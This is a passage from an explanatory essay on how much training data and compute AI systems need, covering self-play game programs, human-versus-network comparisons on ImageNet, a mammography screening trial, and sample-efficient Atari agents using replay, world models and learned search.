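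### Cheaper games and fewer games

Some of these savings came from simulating training games faster. Straka and colleagues wrote a new simulator for Generals.io that can run entirely on a GPU. On one 64-thread computer, the previous simulator played 8,800 turns a second and the new one played 684,000. On a single H200 GPU, the new one reached 42.8 million. At these speeds, the old simulator would have needed more than seven weeks to play the 40 billion turns of the final training run. The new one could play them in about 16 minutes on the H200, so nearly all of the week's training must have been spent running and updating the network.

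Sokota and colleagues likewise wrote a GPU simulator for Stratego, designed for roughly 10 million moves a second. In chess, the network accounts for most of the computation because a search runs it hundreds of times for every move. Braun sped up the network by using less precise arithmetic. Optimised software with 16-bit numbers ran it 1.86 times as fast as the starting version, and switching to 8-bit numbers multiplied the speed by a further 1.31.

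Learning from the games can also take less computing. In both Stratego and Generals.io, the developers trained only on moves with a large advantage, which is the difference between a move's result and the network's prediction. Many turns come from positions where one side has already won, and the network can learn little from them. For Generals.io, Straka and colleagues kept the top quarter of moves and completed twice as many rounds of training in a day. The program learned about as much per turn as before, so this saved computing but not samples, whereas in Stratego the same method saved both.

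Ataraxos is the clearest case of a system that needed far fewer games. When players hide information, self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as it can in StarCraft II. Sokota and colleagues damped these cycles with a penalty that pulls the program towards random moves. They used a strong penalty and large updates to the weights early in training, and a weak penalty and small updates later. The large early updates speed up progress, while the strong penalty stops the program from settling on a narrow style that opponents can exploit.

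Ataraxos still needed 163 million games, even though its new algorithm cut the number by a factor of 30. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, so the program needed about 900 times as many games as a very devoted human player.

Methods that reduce training compute in one game don't always do so in another. Braun tried KataGo's mixture of fast and full searches in chess and dropped it, because fast searches took 43% of the search effort but supplied none of the main training examples. The mixture is worthwhile in Go because games are long and results are scarce, but chess games are shorter, and Braun's network was already learning to judge who was winning.

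Human hints can also reduce the training needed, at least early on. In a separate test, Straka and colleagues rewarded some Generals.io programs for gaining land and troops as well as for winning. These programs led the others by about 150 rating points after a day of training, but by only about 90 after two days. The final program was trained without the extra rewards, but it still needed help at the start, because an untrained program moving at random hardly ever captures a distant base. The developers first placed the two bases a few squares apart and moved them further away as the program improved.

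### Trading training for search

A developer can also spend less on training and let the program search more when it plays. Braun's results show how much this can matter:

| Positions searched per move | Rating of the same chess network |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Without search, the network plays like a club player. Training cost so little partly because the network did not have to play superhuman chess by itself. Search at the highest setting takes less than five seconds per move on one GPU.

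At Braun's rental rate of about 9 cents per GPU-hour, five seconds of search per move cost a little over a hundredth of a cent. After roughly 350,000 moves, or about 7,000 games, playing would have cost as much as training. A developer who expects to use a system heavily may save money by training it for longer.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the trade-off between computing during training and computing during play in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and found a simple relationship between the two. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the programs always searched 64 positions per move in training, and only the amount of search during play varied.

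The reason for an exchange is easiest to see if rating rises with the logarithm of both. In that case,

rating = A log T + B log S + constant

where T is the computing spent on training, S is the computing spent on each move, and A and B are constants for the game. If a developer multiplies T by k, the program can divide S by k^(A/B) and stay equally strong. With A equal to B, for instance, ten times the training would replace nine-tenths of the search.

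Decent evidence supports both halves of the formula. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises results from Hex, Connect Four and Pentago in which rating rose with the logarithm of training compute. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's rating rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of positions searched. Braun's chess ratings fit this pattern less well. Increasing the search from 100 positions to 1,000 added 469 points, but increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137, so more search eventually becomes a poor substitute for a better network.

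Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in just one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up.

Some networks now play well without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the best KataGo network from about 2022 played like a weak professional with no search, and was far stronger than the top human player when it searched 512 positions per move. The Generals.io program never searches, and it chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds on a laptop without a GPU.

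Ataraxos trains without search but uses it in real matches. Picking a move straight from the network takes about 0.004 seconds on an H100, while searching takes about 1.26 seconds, so searching in training as well would have made each training move about 300 times slower. The search added only about 120 rating points in Stratego. In Barrage, a faster version of the game with eight pieces a side, the network alone beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each. The low-cost systems for Stratego and Generals.io therefore depend little on search during play, whereas Braun's chess system needs it.

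### Conditions behind the low prices

Every system in the table learned a game with exact rules in a fast simulator. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 games from the public server, and it matched the official game on every square after every turn. Few tasks outside games can be simulated this accurately. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to decisions for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

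These prices also exclude the cost of developing the training method. Braun's $43.20 covers one run and excludes the development experiments, which included several earlier training campaigns and many ideas that failed. For Generals.io, the final run took 672 GPU-hours, and the comparison experiments published with it took another 2,878. Later developers can reuse the method for the same game at the lower price, but a new game may need its own experiments.

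Training the strongest players is still expensive, even though costs have fallen. After the first KataGo run, Wu and a group of volunteers kept training larger networks. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest one available for their study had taken at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days and 56.6 million games, about 31 times the computing of the original run. That is still less computing than ELF OpenGo used to reach a much lower level. But if rating rises with the logarithm of computing, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. Even this network had weaknesses that much weaker players could exploit.

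## Whether machines beat people at image classification, and on how much data

The samples for image classification have to come from the outside world, and for years people had to label most of them. Self-play works for Go because the rules determine who has won a game, but no such rule determines which photographs show a Siberian husky.

Neural networks have nevertheless had a reputation for beating people at image classification since 2015. That reputation is based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from web searches that held 14.2 million images by 2014. An annual contest used 1,000 of its categories, more than a tenth of them dog breeds, and gave entrants 1,281,167 labelled training images, with 732 to 1,300 per category. Here, a sample means one labelled training image.

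Each contest image has one official label. Online workers voted on whether the image showed the category that someone had searched for. A program in the contest names five categories for each image, and its top-5 error is the percentage of images whose official label is not among the five.

### One person's score

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared two people with GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest. One person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about a minute each, choosing from a list that showed 13 example pictures for each category. That person's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Later networks beat the human score.

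The second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258. Their error rate was 12.0%, more than twice GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the mistakes occurred because the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list.

The 5.1% figure mostly reflects how thoroughly one person had learned ImageNet's categories. Confusing similar breeds or species accounted for 37% of that person's errors, and overlooking the right category accounted for another 24%. Small or thin objects were involved in about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors but none of the person's. On the 204 images that two people labelled, GoogLeNet's error rate was 4.9%, while both people were wrong on only 2.4%.

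In early 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft announced a top-5 error of 4.94% and put "surpassing human-level performance" in their paper's title. By the end of the year, a combination of networks from the same group had reached 3.57%. The first result beat the person's score by less than chance could explain, since with 1,500 images that score could move by about 1.1 percentage points either way. The second margin was larger than that, but the comparison was still with one person and on a lenient measure. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a program that cannot tell turtles apart can name all five and be marked correct.

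### Five people and better labels

Allowing only one guess can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, and a program that names the mug is marked wrong if the official label is "desk". Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, therefore allowed one guess but accepted any correct label. Three of the researchers spent three months checking 182,597 different predictions that 72 networks had made about 40,683 images. They asked a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds, and the team wrote a 400-page guide to the categories.

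Five of the researchers then trained for two months and labelled 2,000 images, which took the median labeller 36 hours. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that copied ImageNet's collection method. The labellers could consult the guide and 100 training pictures for each category. Three had seen the test images during the earlier checking, so they waited six months before training. The two who had never seen the test images both scored higher than the best network.

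| Percentage correct | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixRes, the best network tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A, lowest overall | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C, best on objects | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person E, best on ImageNet | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

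Shankar and colleagues describe the newest networks as on a par with their best labeller. That slightly overstates the networks' accuracy, because a paired comparison on the ImageNet images favoured person E over FixRes (p = 0.037). All five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature.

People did much better on the 590 categories of objects than on animals. On objects, the best person scored about 4 points higher than the best network on ImageNet and more than 10 points higher on the newer images, and even person A was well ahead. The ten images that all five people got wrong showed nine dogs and a monkey. The 27 images that every network got wrong included a cup and a nail.

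Two years later, the networks had caught up. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, studied a network with 3 billion weights that had made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 ImageNet images. A panel of five reviewed all 676 and found that in 298 of them the network's answer was right or defensible, or the official label was faulty. In the title's example, the network answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel whose official label was "dough".

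The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be obvious to anyone who understood the categories, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The network was more accurate on average than an expert, but it made an obvious mistake on roughly one image in 130.

On the 1,000 ImageNet images that people had labelled, this network scored 97.8% with the corrected labels. A second network, which combined several trained versions of a model, scored 98.6%, while person E scored 97.4%. Person E did better on objects, with 99.0% to the second network's 98.8%, a difference of one photograph out of about 590. On animals and other living things, the second network led by three points. By 2022, networks had beaten the best person anyone had tested on ImageNet's own images. However, the people tested were machine-learning researchers who had studied dog breeds for a few months, and a professional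 dog judge might have done better.

### Why accuracy falls on new images

On the newer images, all five of Shankar's labellers scored within one percentage point of their ImageNet results, while every network's score fell by 5 to 8 points. A network can score well on ImageNet's own images by learning anything that predicts ImageNet's labels, including the habits of the people who compiled the dataset.

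*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) measured how well networks predict which of several correct labels ImageNet uses. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and the official label could have been any of them. A program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label for "desktop computer" images about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which correct answer ImageNet's labellers tended to choose, which is no use outside ImageNet.

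Some networks reproduce the labellers' mistakes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images. EVA-02, a network tuned on ImageNet, scored 90% on the new labels, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a general chatbot model from 2024. But on images where the new labellers found only one correct category and it differed from the official label, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%.

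Networks can also rely on things that usually accompany an object. Vasudevan and colleagues traced one mistake, a hammer that their network classified as a shovel, to the ten training pictures most like it. All ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors, as the hammer was. A network that uses such cues does well as long as they accompany the same objects in new photographs.

Another cue is texture. If an image has the outline of an aeroplane and the surface of elephant skin, adults go by the outline about 96% of the time, whereas standard networks typically do so only 20–40% of the time. Blur or noise can destroy a texture while leaving the outline visible. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the networks' preference for texture without collecting more images. They began training with blurred,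 faint, low-contrast pictures, roughly as a newborn sees, and gradually sharpened them to match how human vision develops up to the age of 25.

With 1.5 million images, this training raised how often one network chose shape over texture from 34% to 90%. The networks were also more robust to damaged images. The version with the strongest shape preference lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, but a milder version chose shape 70% of the time and its accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. The preference for shape was weaker when the researchers showed the same degrees of blur and contrast in random order. So part of this fragility comes from the training procedure, and spending money on more of the usual images may not be the cheapest way to remove it.

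The drop on ImageNetV2 is probably smaller than it looks. When Vasudevan's panel examined 100 of their network's apparent mistakes on that set, 47 were correct answers or faulty labels, about the same share as on ImageNet. If that share holds for the rest of the mistakes, correcting the labels would roughly halve the gap between the two sets.

### People against newer models

The best image networks of 2025 still lose about 7 points on the newer images. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared several of them using one guess and one official label per image:

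| Percentage correct | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

ObjectNet consists of deliberately difficult photographs of objects in varied settings. DINOv3 improved on its predecessor by almost 13 points on ObjectNet but by only about one on ImageNet, so ImageNet alone is now a poor measure of how fast networks are improving. These scores can't be compared with those of Shankar's labellers, because the labellers could give any correct label.

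Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested people and networks on the same altered images in *LAION-C*. Older tests of this kind added blur or noise, but training sets of billions of web images already contain plenty of both. The team therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials, sorting images into 16 broad categories such as "boat" and "dog". They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, had two more seconds to answer, and could earn cash bonuses for good scores.

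The best network clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions: stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark. They did about equally well on the other three. One of those three breaks the picture into bent vertical lines, and at its strongest setting people beat every network. A few years earlier, people did far better than networks on tests like this.

The comparison uses the best of 58 networks separately for each distortion, which favours the machines a little. The human participants were students who had a few seconds per image, and they are easier to beat than trained labellers with much more time. But neither caveat explains the large leads on three distortions that the networks had almost certainly never been trained on.

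Training on samples of a particular distortion greatly improves a network's accuracy on it. Li and colleagues trained one network further on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on the sticker images and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics. Developers can get this kind of robustness only for distortions they anticipate, because they have to collect samples first.

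In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that models usually beat people on clear or barely altered images, but people often did better when heavy blur had removed most of the fine detail. The study ranked distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, so that blur could be compared with noise that was equally hard for people. People also tended to fail on the same images as one another, and no model's errors matched theirs as closely.

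Human labellers are no longer a reliable standard either. After their careful relabelling, Kisel and colleagues took images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels and showed annotators the competing answers without saying which was GPT-4o's. For about half of the disputed images with a single label, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

### A trial in breast screening

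In medicine, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious patch is cancer, which makes it a better check on a label than another person's opinion. The clearest test so far is MASAI, a randomised trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Half of the women had the programme's standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, a trained network first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

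The first results, in 2023, covered 80,033 women. Radiologists using the network found 244 cancers and recalled 861 women for further tests, while those without it found 203 cancers and recalled 817. The network reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345.

Finding more cancers is not always better, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the radiologists missed. In the final results, from 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the network and 1.76 without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the results established that the new procedure was no worse.

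A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial compared two ways of organising specialists. It shows that a narrow system can help a screening programme find more cancers with less work. The trial did not test whether the network alone would beat the best radiologist, which a hospital has less need to know.

### How many images it takes

A network trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images can beat some trained people. In Shankar's test, one such network, AdvProp, scored 93.6%, ahead of person A's 91.9%. FixRes, which had first trained on about a billion Instagram images, nearly a thousand times as many, scored 95.5%. It made about 30% fewer errors than AdvProp on ImageNet, but only about 11% fewer on the newer images. The two networks also differed in design, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

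The labellers had far fewer pictures to learn from, at most 100 per category to consult and 3,000 for practice. But they had also seen things like cups and dogs all their lives, so the numbers are hard to compare.

Nobody could label a billion images with that much care. The people in Shankar's test took a median of 26 seconds per image. At that speed, labelling ImageNet's training set would take one person between four and five years of full-time work, and labelling 3 billion images would take almost 11,000 years. Developers have instead turned to information that already comes with the images, or to methods that need no labels at all:

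| Network | Images before any training on ImageNet labels | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | none | ImageNet labels only |
| FixRes (2019) | about 1 billion | hashtags |
| Vasudevan's larger network (2022) | about 3 billion | category labels in a private Google collection |
| SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder (2025) | more than 40 billion image-text pairs | text that accompanied the images |
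| DINOv3 (2025) | 1.7 billion, plus smaller public collections | the images alone |

In image-text training, a network learns to match each picture with its own text rather than the text of other pictures. People wrote this text for their own reasons, at no cost to the developer. It is often vague or wrong, so developers use more of it to compensate.

DINOv3 uses self-supervised training, which derives its targets from the images instead of from human labels. The network learns to give similar descriptions of several overlapping pieces cut from the same photograph, and to predict descriptions of small patches that have been hidden. A slowly changing copy of the network produces the target descriptions. The main phase of training ran on 256 GPUs for a million updates of 4,096 images each, or about 4.1 billion images counting repeats.

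This greatly reduces the need for labels but does not remove it. DINOv3 learns to group similar pictures without learning their names. To get the scores in the earlier table, Siméoni and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and used ImageNet's labelled images to fit a simple formula that turns the network's descriptions of pictures into category names. Labels also influenced the choice of training pictures, because the team searched for images that resembled those in existing research collections and trained on some of those collections directly.

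The choice of training images had a large effect on accuracy. The team started with 17 billion public Instagram images and kept 1.7 billion that covered a wide range of subjects evenly. In a shorter experiment, they trained one network on unselected images and another on their final mixture, with the same number of updates. The final mixture raised accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%. On a test of plant and animal species, where an even spread of subjects matters more, it raised accuracy from 70.1% to 87.0%.

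## How agents learn a video game from two hours of play

When developers cannot get more samples, their agents have to learn more from the ones they have. Researchers often work on this problem using Atari 100k, a test in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns each of 26 old video games from only 100,000 steps of play. In each step, which counts as one sample, the agent sees the screen and picks a joystick action, and the game repeats that action for four frames. At 60 frames per second, 100,000 steps last about 1 hour and 51 minutes.

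Earlier agents had far more practice. DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned each game from 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first to pass the human reference score in all 57 games of a larger collection, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or over 40 years of play. An Atari 100k agent gets 1/500 of DQN's practice and 1/200,000 of Agent57's.

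### The score

Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. *Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025) lists the game scores used in this calculation. In Pong, for example, random play loses by an average of 20.7 points and the human player wins by 14.6. An agent called EfficientZero wins by 20.1, so its score is (20.1 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 1.16.

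### Replaying stored steps

The simplest way to learn more from the same amount of play is to store each step, including the picture, the action, the reward and the next picture. Training draws random batches from this store, so one step can contribute to many updates of the weights.

Slightly altering the stored pictures also helps, because the network cannot rely on exact pixels. Robine and colleagues shifted each picture a little and varied its brightness. When they left out these changes, their agent's score in Pong fell from 12.6 to −20.6, which is no better than random play.

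Training an agent for longer on the same steps can lower its scores. The same team quadrupled the training of their agent, SGF, without giving it any more play, and its scores fell in all five games they tried, including by half in Ms. Pac-Man. A network that trains heavily on its first few thousand steps can fit them so closely that it learns poorly from later ones.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem with periodic resets. It makes eight updates for each step of play, compared with DQN's one update for every four steps. After every 40,000 updates, it replaces the weights in its last layers with random ones and moves those in its earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps all the stored steps, so the network can quickly relearn the game from them. BBF also uses a much larger network than earlier agents of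 its kind.

### Practising inside a world model

DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to predict the game and then practises on its own predictions. The predictor is a world model. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, describe an agent of this type, which works as follows:

1. The agent plays the real game for a while and stores the steps.
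2. The world model learns to compress each picture into a short code. Given a code and an action, it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game ends.
3. Training picks a stored situation and lets the agent play on from there inside the world model for 15 steps, without running the game.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the 15th step. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose actions that led to more predicted reward.
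5. The agent returns to the real game with its new weights and collects more steps.

DreamerV3 practises for about 1.5 billion imagined steps in each game, according to Robine and colleagues. That is roughly three years of play at normal speed, with 15,000 imagined steps for every real one.

The agent can learn bad habits from errors in the world model. If the model predicts a reward where the game has none, the agent will learn to pursue it. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) therefore chose reward predictors that rarely gave false alarms, even if they missed some real rewards.

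### Searching inside a learned model

EfficientZero looks ahead through possible moves, as AlphaZero does. It isn't given the game's rules, so it searches using a learned model of the game. The model has to predict rewards and how well the game is going, but not what the screen will look like.

EfficientZero also recomputes what old steps should teach. A typical training target for the value of a position is

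r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s_k)

Here r₁ to r_k are the rewards recorded over the next k steps, V(s_k) is the network's estimate of the reward still to come after those steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If we ignore γ, an agent that recorded rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and whose early network predicted 2 more points, had a target of 3. If a better network later predicts 6 more points from the same position, the target becomes 7. The agent can therefore learn something new from an old recording without playing any more. It can also repeat its search from stored positions to get better move suggestions.

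Its successor, EfficientZero V2, samples a limited number of actions and searches mostly among the promising ones, so a small search is enough. It reached a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, according to the essay that prompted Byrnes's comments on sample efficiency.

### What a high mean hides

The table gives each agent's mean and median score over the 26 games and its approximate training time per game on one V100 GPU. SPR learns from replayed steps and gets extra feedback by predicting its own future codes. IRIS trains in a world model that generates every imagined picture in full. The comparison by Robine and colleagues gives no training times for the last two agents.

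| Agent | Main method | Mean | Median | V100 hours per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | replay | 0.62 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| SGF | world model | 0.88 | 0.15 | 3 |
| IRIS | world model | 1.05 | 0.29 | 168 |
| DreamerV3 (2023 version) | world model | 1.12 | 0.49 | 12 |
| EfficientZero | search in a learned model | 1.94 | 1.09 | 29 |
| BBF | many updates with resets | 2.25 | 0.92 | — |
| EfficientZero V2 | search in a learned model | 2.43 | 1.29 | — |

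DreamerV3's mean score is above the human level, but it beat the reference player in only nine of the 25 games for which the comparison lists its score. EfficientZero beat the player in 14 of 26. It scored 414 points in Breakout, where the human scored 30.5, giving it a normalised score of 14.3 for that game. Without Breakout, its mean normalised score falls from 1.94 to 1.45. If each game's normalised score were capped at 1, the mean across all 26 would be 0.63.

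The median is less sensitive to a few huge scores, but it doesn't show how badly an agent does in its worst games. In ten of the 26 games, none of the first five agents in the table reached the human score. The best of the five reached 86% of the human score in Bank Heist, but only 11% in Alien, 2% in Seaquest and 1% in Private Eye.

Private Eye is a detective game in which the player must travel around a city to find clues, and most actions earn nothing. Suppose a reward comes only after ten correct choices in a row, from six possible actions each time. Random play would succeed once in about 60 million attempts, but 100,000 steps allow only 10,000 attempts. The agent will almost certainly never see the reward, and it can't learn where the reward is by replaying its failures.

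A world model has the same problem, because it learns from what the agent has seen. Kim notes that random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Hero and Frostbite, so a world model trained on it cannot simulate those stages. One remedy is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 did this, but it had billions of frames to explore. People do not explore at random, because they have expectations about what keys, ladders and monsters do.

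An agent can fail this way even in a simple game. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road, and DreamerV3 scored 0. For this game, Robine and colleagues made SGF choose its favoured action almost every time, a special setting they took from an earlier agent. With it, SGF scored 11.9, compared with a human reference score of 29.6.

### Who the reference player is

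A score above 1 does not make an agent superhuman in the sense used here, because the reference player is not an expert. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-World Models* that the human player is allowed no more practice on each game than the agents. In DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN, the reference player was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

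This makes the test a reasonable comparison of what two hours of practice can teach. It is a poor guide to the highest level that people reach. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed measuring Atari agents against human records instead, and the difference is often enormous:

| Game | Reference player | EfficientZero | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.1 | 21 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 414 | 864 |
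| Asterix | 8,503 | 25,558 | 1,000,000 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 13,782 | 2,400,000 |

EfficientZero beats the reference player in all four games but comes close to the record only in Pong, where nobody can win by more than 21 points. Records in some games reflect endurance as well as skill, because a record attempt can last many hours. Researchers usually stop an agent's game after about 30 minutes, which may explain part of the gap in Asterix and Q*bert. The time limit does not affect the comparison in Breakout, where the record is the score for clearing both walls of bricks.

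The games are also easier to predict than most real tasks. In Atari 100k, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Robine and colleagues designed SGF for predictable games and say it would need changes to handle chance.

### What each real step costs

EfficientZero trains for 29 hours, which is just over a second of V100 time per step, although a step takes only 1/15 of a second to play. SPR uses about a twelfth of a second per step. IRIS uses six seconds, largely because generating every imagined image is slow, but it scores lower than EfficientZero, so more computing per step is not enough by itself to raise scores. SGF imagines as many steps as DreamerV3 in a quarter of the time, but scores lower than DreamerV3.

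These times are approximate because Robine and colleagues converted results from different GPUs by assuming that an A100 is twice as fast as a V100 and a P100 is half as fast.

An agent can use more computation per step without using more in total. Each BBF update takes more computation than a DQN update because BBF's network is larger, but BBF makes only 800,000 updates, whereas DQN made about 12.5 million over its 50 million steps.

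Saving steps matters little for Atari, since a computer can generate thousands per second. The extra computing is easier to justify when each sample is expensive, as with the household robot described earlier.

### Harder games and recorded play

Crafter, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft, gives agents 10 million steps, a hundred times the Atari limit. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. An agent's overall score is close to the geometric mean of its success rates, so succeeding often at one achievement doesn't make up for failing at several others.

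DreamerV3 scored at most 39.6%, compared with 50.5% for human experts. Burchi and Timofte found that its compressed codes for the picture sometimes lost small details, such as diamonds and arrows, so the agent could not see them. Their agent, EMERALD, keeps a code for each part of the picture and scored 58.1%. It processed 27 steps per second on a single RTX 3090 gaming GPU. At that speed, 10 million steps would take a little over four days.

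EMERALD's lead over the experts is less clear than it looks from the overall score. EMERALD found a diamond in 0.5% of games, while the experts did so in 12%. EMERALD planted a sapling in 99.9% of games and the experts in only 24%, but the experts collected one in 67%, so they probably didn't bother with some achievements they could easily have managed.

DreamerV3 also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft itself, without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to find them without playing the game during training. Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, used the recordings to work out which events deserved a reward, and then had the agent practise inside the model. According to the essay Byrnes was discussing, earlier methods that learned from recordings used 100 times as much data and did much worse.

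Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and the 2,500 hours of recorded play it learned from is a lot of practice by human standards. But the method avoids trial and error in the real game, an advantage that would matter for a robot that could break something. It also needs little keyboard and mouse data. With such data for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model could predict the effects of actions almost as well as with data for all of them.

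### One world model for many games

The agents in the Atari table learn each game separately, with a new set of weights. The agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* plays all 26 games with one set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report a mean score of 1.10, close to the 1.14 they measured for 26 separate agents of an earlier type, STORM. The combined agent takes up half as much storage. Training took about 3.5 hours per game on RTX 4090 gaming GPUs. The combined agent still needed 100,000 steps in every game, so sharing the weights did not reduce the amount of play required.

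Kim tested how the size of a world model affects what it learns from limited data. For each game, Kim trained separate models with between 6 million and 300 million weights on 100,000 recorded steps from an expert agent, mixed with random actions that became rarer over time. In 12 games, larger models predicted unseen steps better. In six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the largest models did worse because they memorised the recordings. Size made little difference in another six, and in the last two, predictions got worse and then better as size increased.

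When Kim trained one model on all 26 games, making it larger never hurt its performance. That model had 26 times as much data, which could explain some of the difference. In a small follow-up, however, Kim replaced half of one game's data with data from another, and larger models were then less prone to memorise the first game. Models trained on a single game still predicted that game better than a combined model of the same size.

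Agents that trained entirely inside the best separate models reached a median score of 0.77 on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert agent, not a human, is 1. The 100,000 recorded steps understate the experience involved, because the expert that recorded them had practised for up to about 100 million steps. The experiment shows that a short record of good play can contain enough information to recover most of an expert's skill, but not that an agent could gather such a record from scratch in two hours.

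### Reading the rules

A learner that can read a game's source code does not have to discover the rules by playing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the language model GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the code of a simulated task, wrote an ordinary program to perform it, then tested and revised the program. The finished program ran without the language model.

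The 16 tasks included small StarCraft battles, mazes and simulated vehicles, but no Atari games. The programs beat a standard trial-and-error learner on 15 of them. In DoorKey, where the player must find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of testing to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. The saving was much smaller for a walking robot, which took about 530,000 steps, compared with 633,000 with the standard learner. DreamerV3 also ended with better scores on both walking tasks.

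Reading a game's code helps when rewards are rare, because the code specifies what earns them. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards from four StarCraft battles, the standard learner won no games. The programs Codex wrote still won every game in three of the battles, but their win rate in the fourth fell from 85% to 56%.

But access to the code accounts for only part of the saving. Without it, Codex still solved all four mazes every time, and its average results were worse on eight of the 16 tasks, better on three and equal on five. Much of its advantage must therefore come from what the language model had already learned and its ability to reason from a description of the task. The step counts leave out the data that trained the language model and the computing that Codex used. Like the other learners' counts, they also exclude steps from separate tests whose results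 Codex never received.

### Whether imagined play counts

DreamerV3 practices a single Atari game for two hours, or for about three years if imagined steps count. Byrnes thinks whether to count them depends on the purpose of the comparison. He accepts that replay and imagined practice are useful to a developer with plenty of computing power and little data, but he considers them largely irrelevant to comparing people with machines. He holds that AlphaZero's tens of millions of games matter even if only a few needed a real simulator.

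His reason is that people have little time for the same kind of practice. Someone replaying a chess game or an embarrassing memory in their head is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so the replay takes the place of new experience. A computer, by contrast, can add thousands of imagined steps to each real one.

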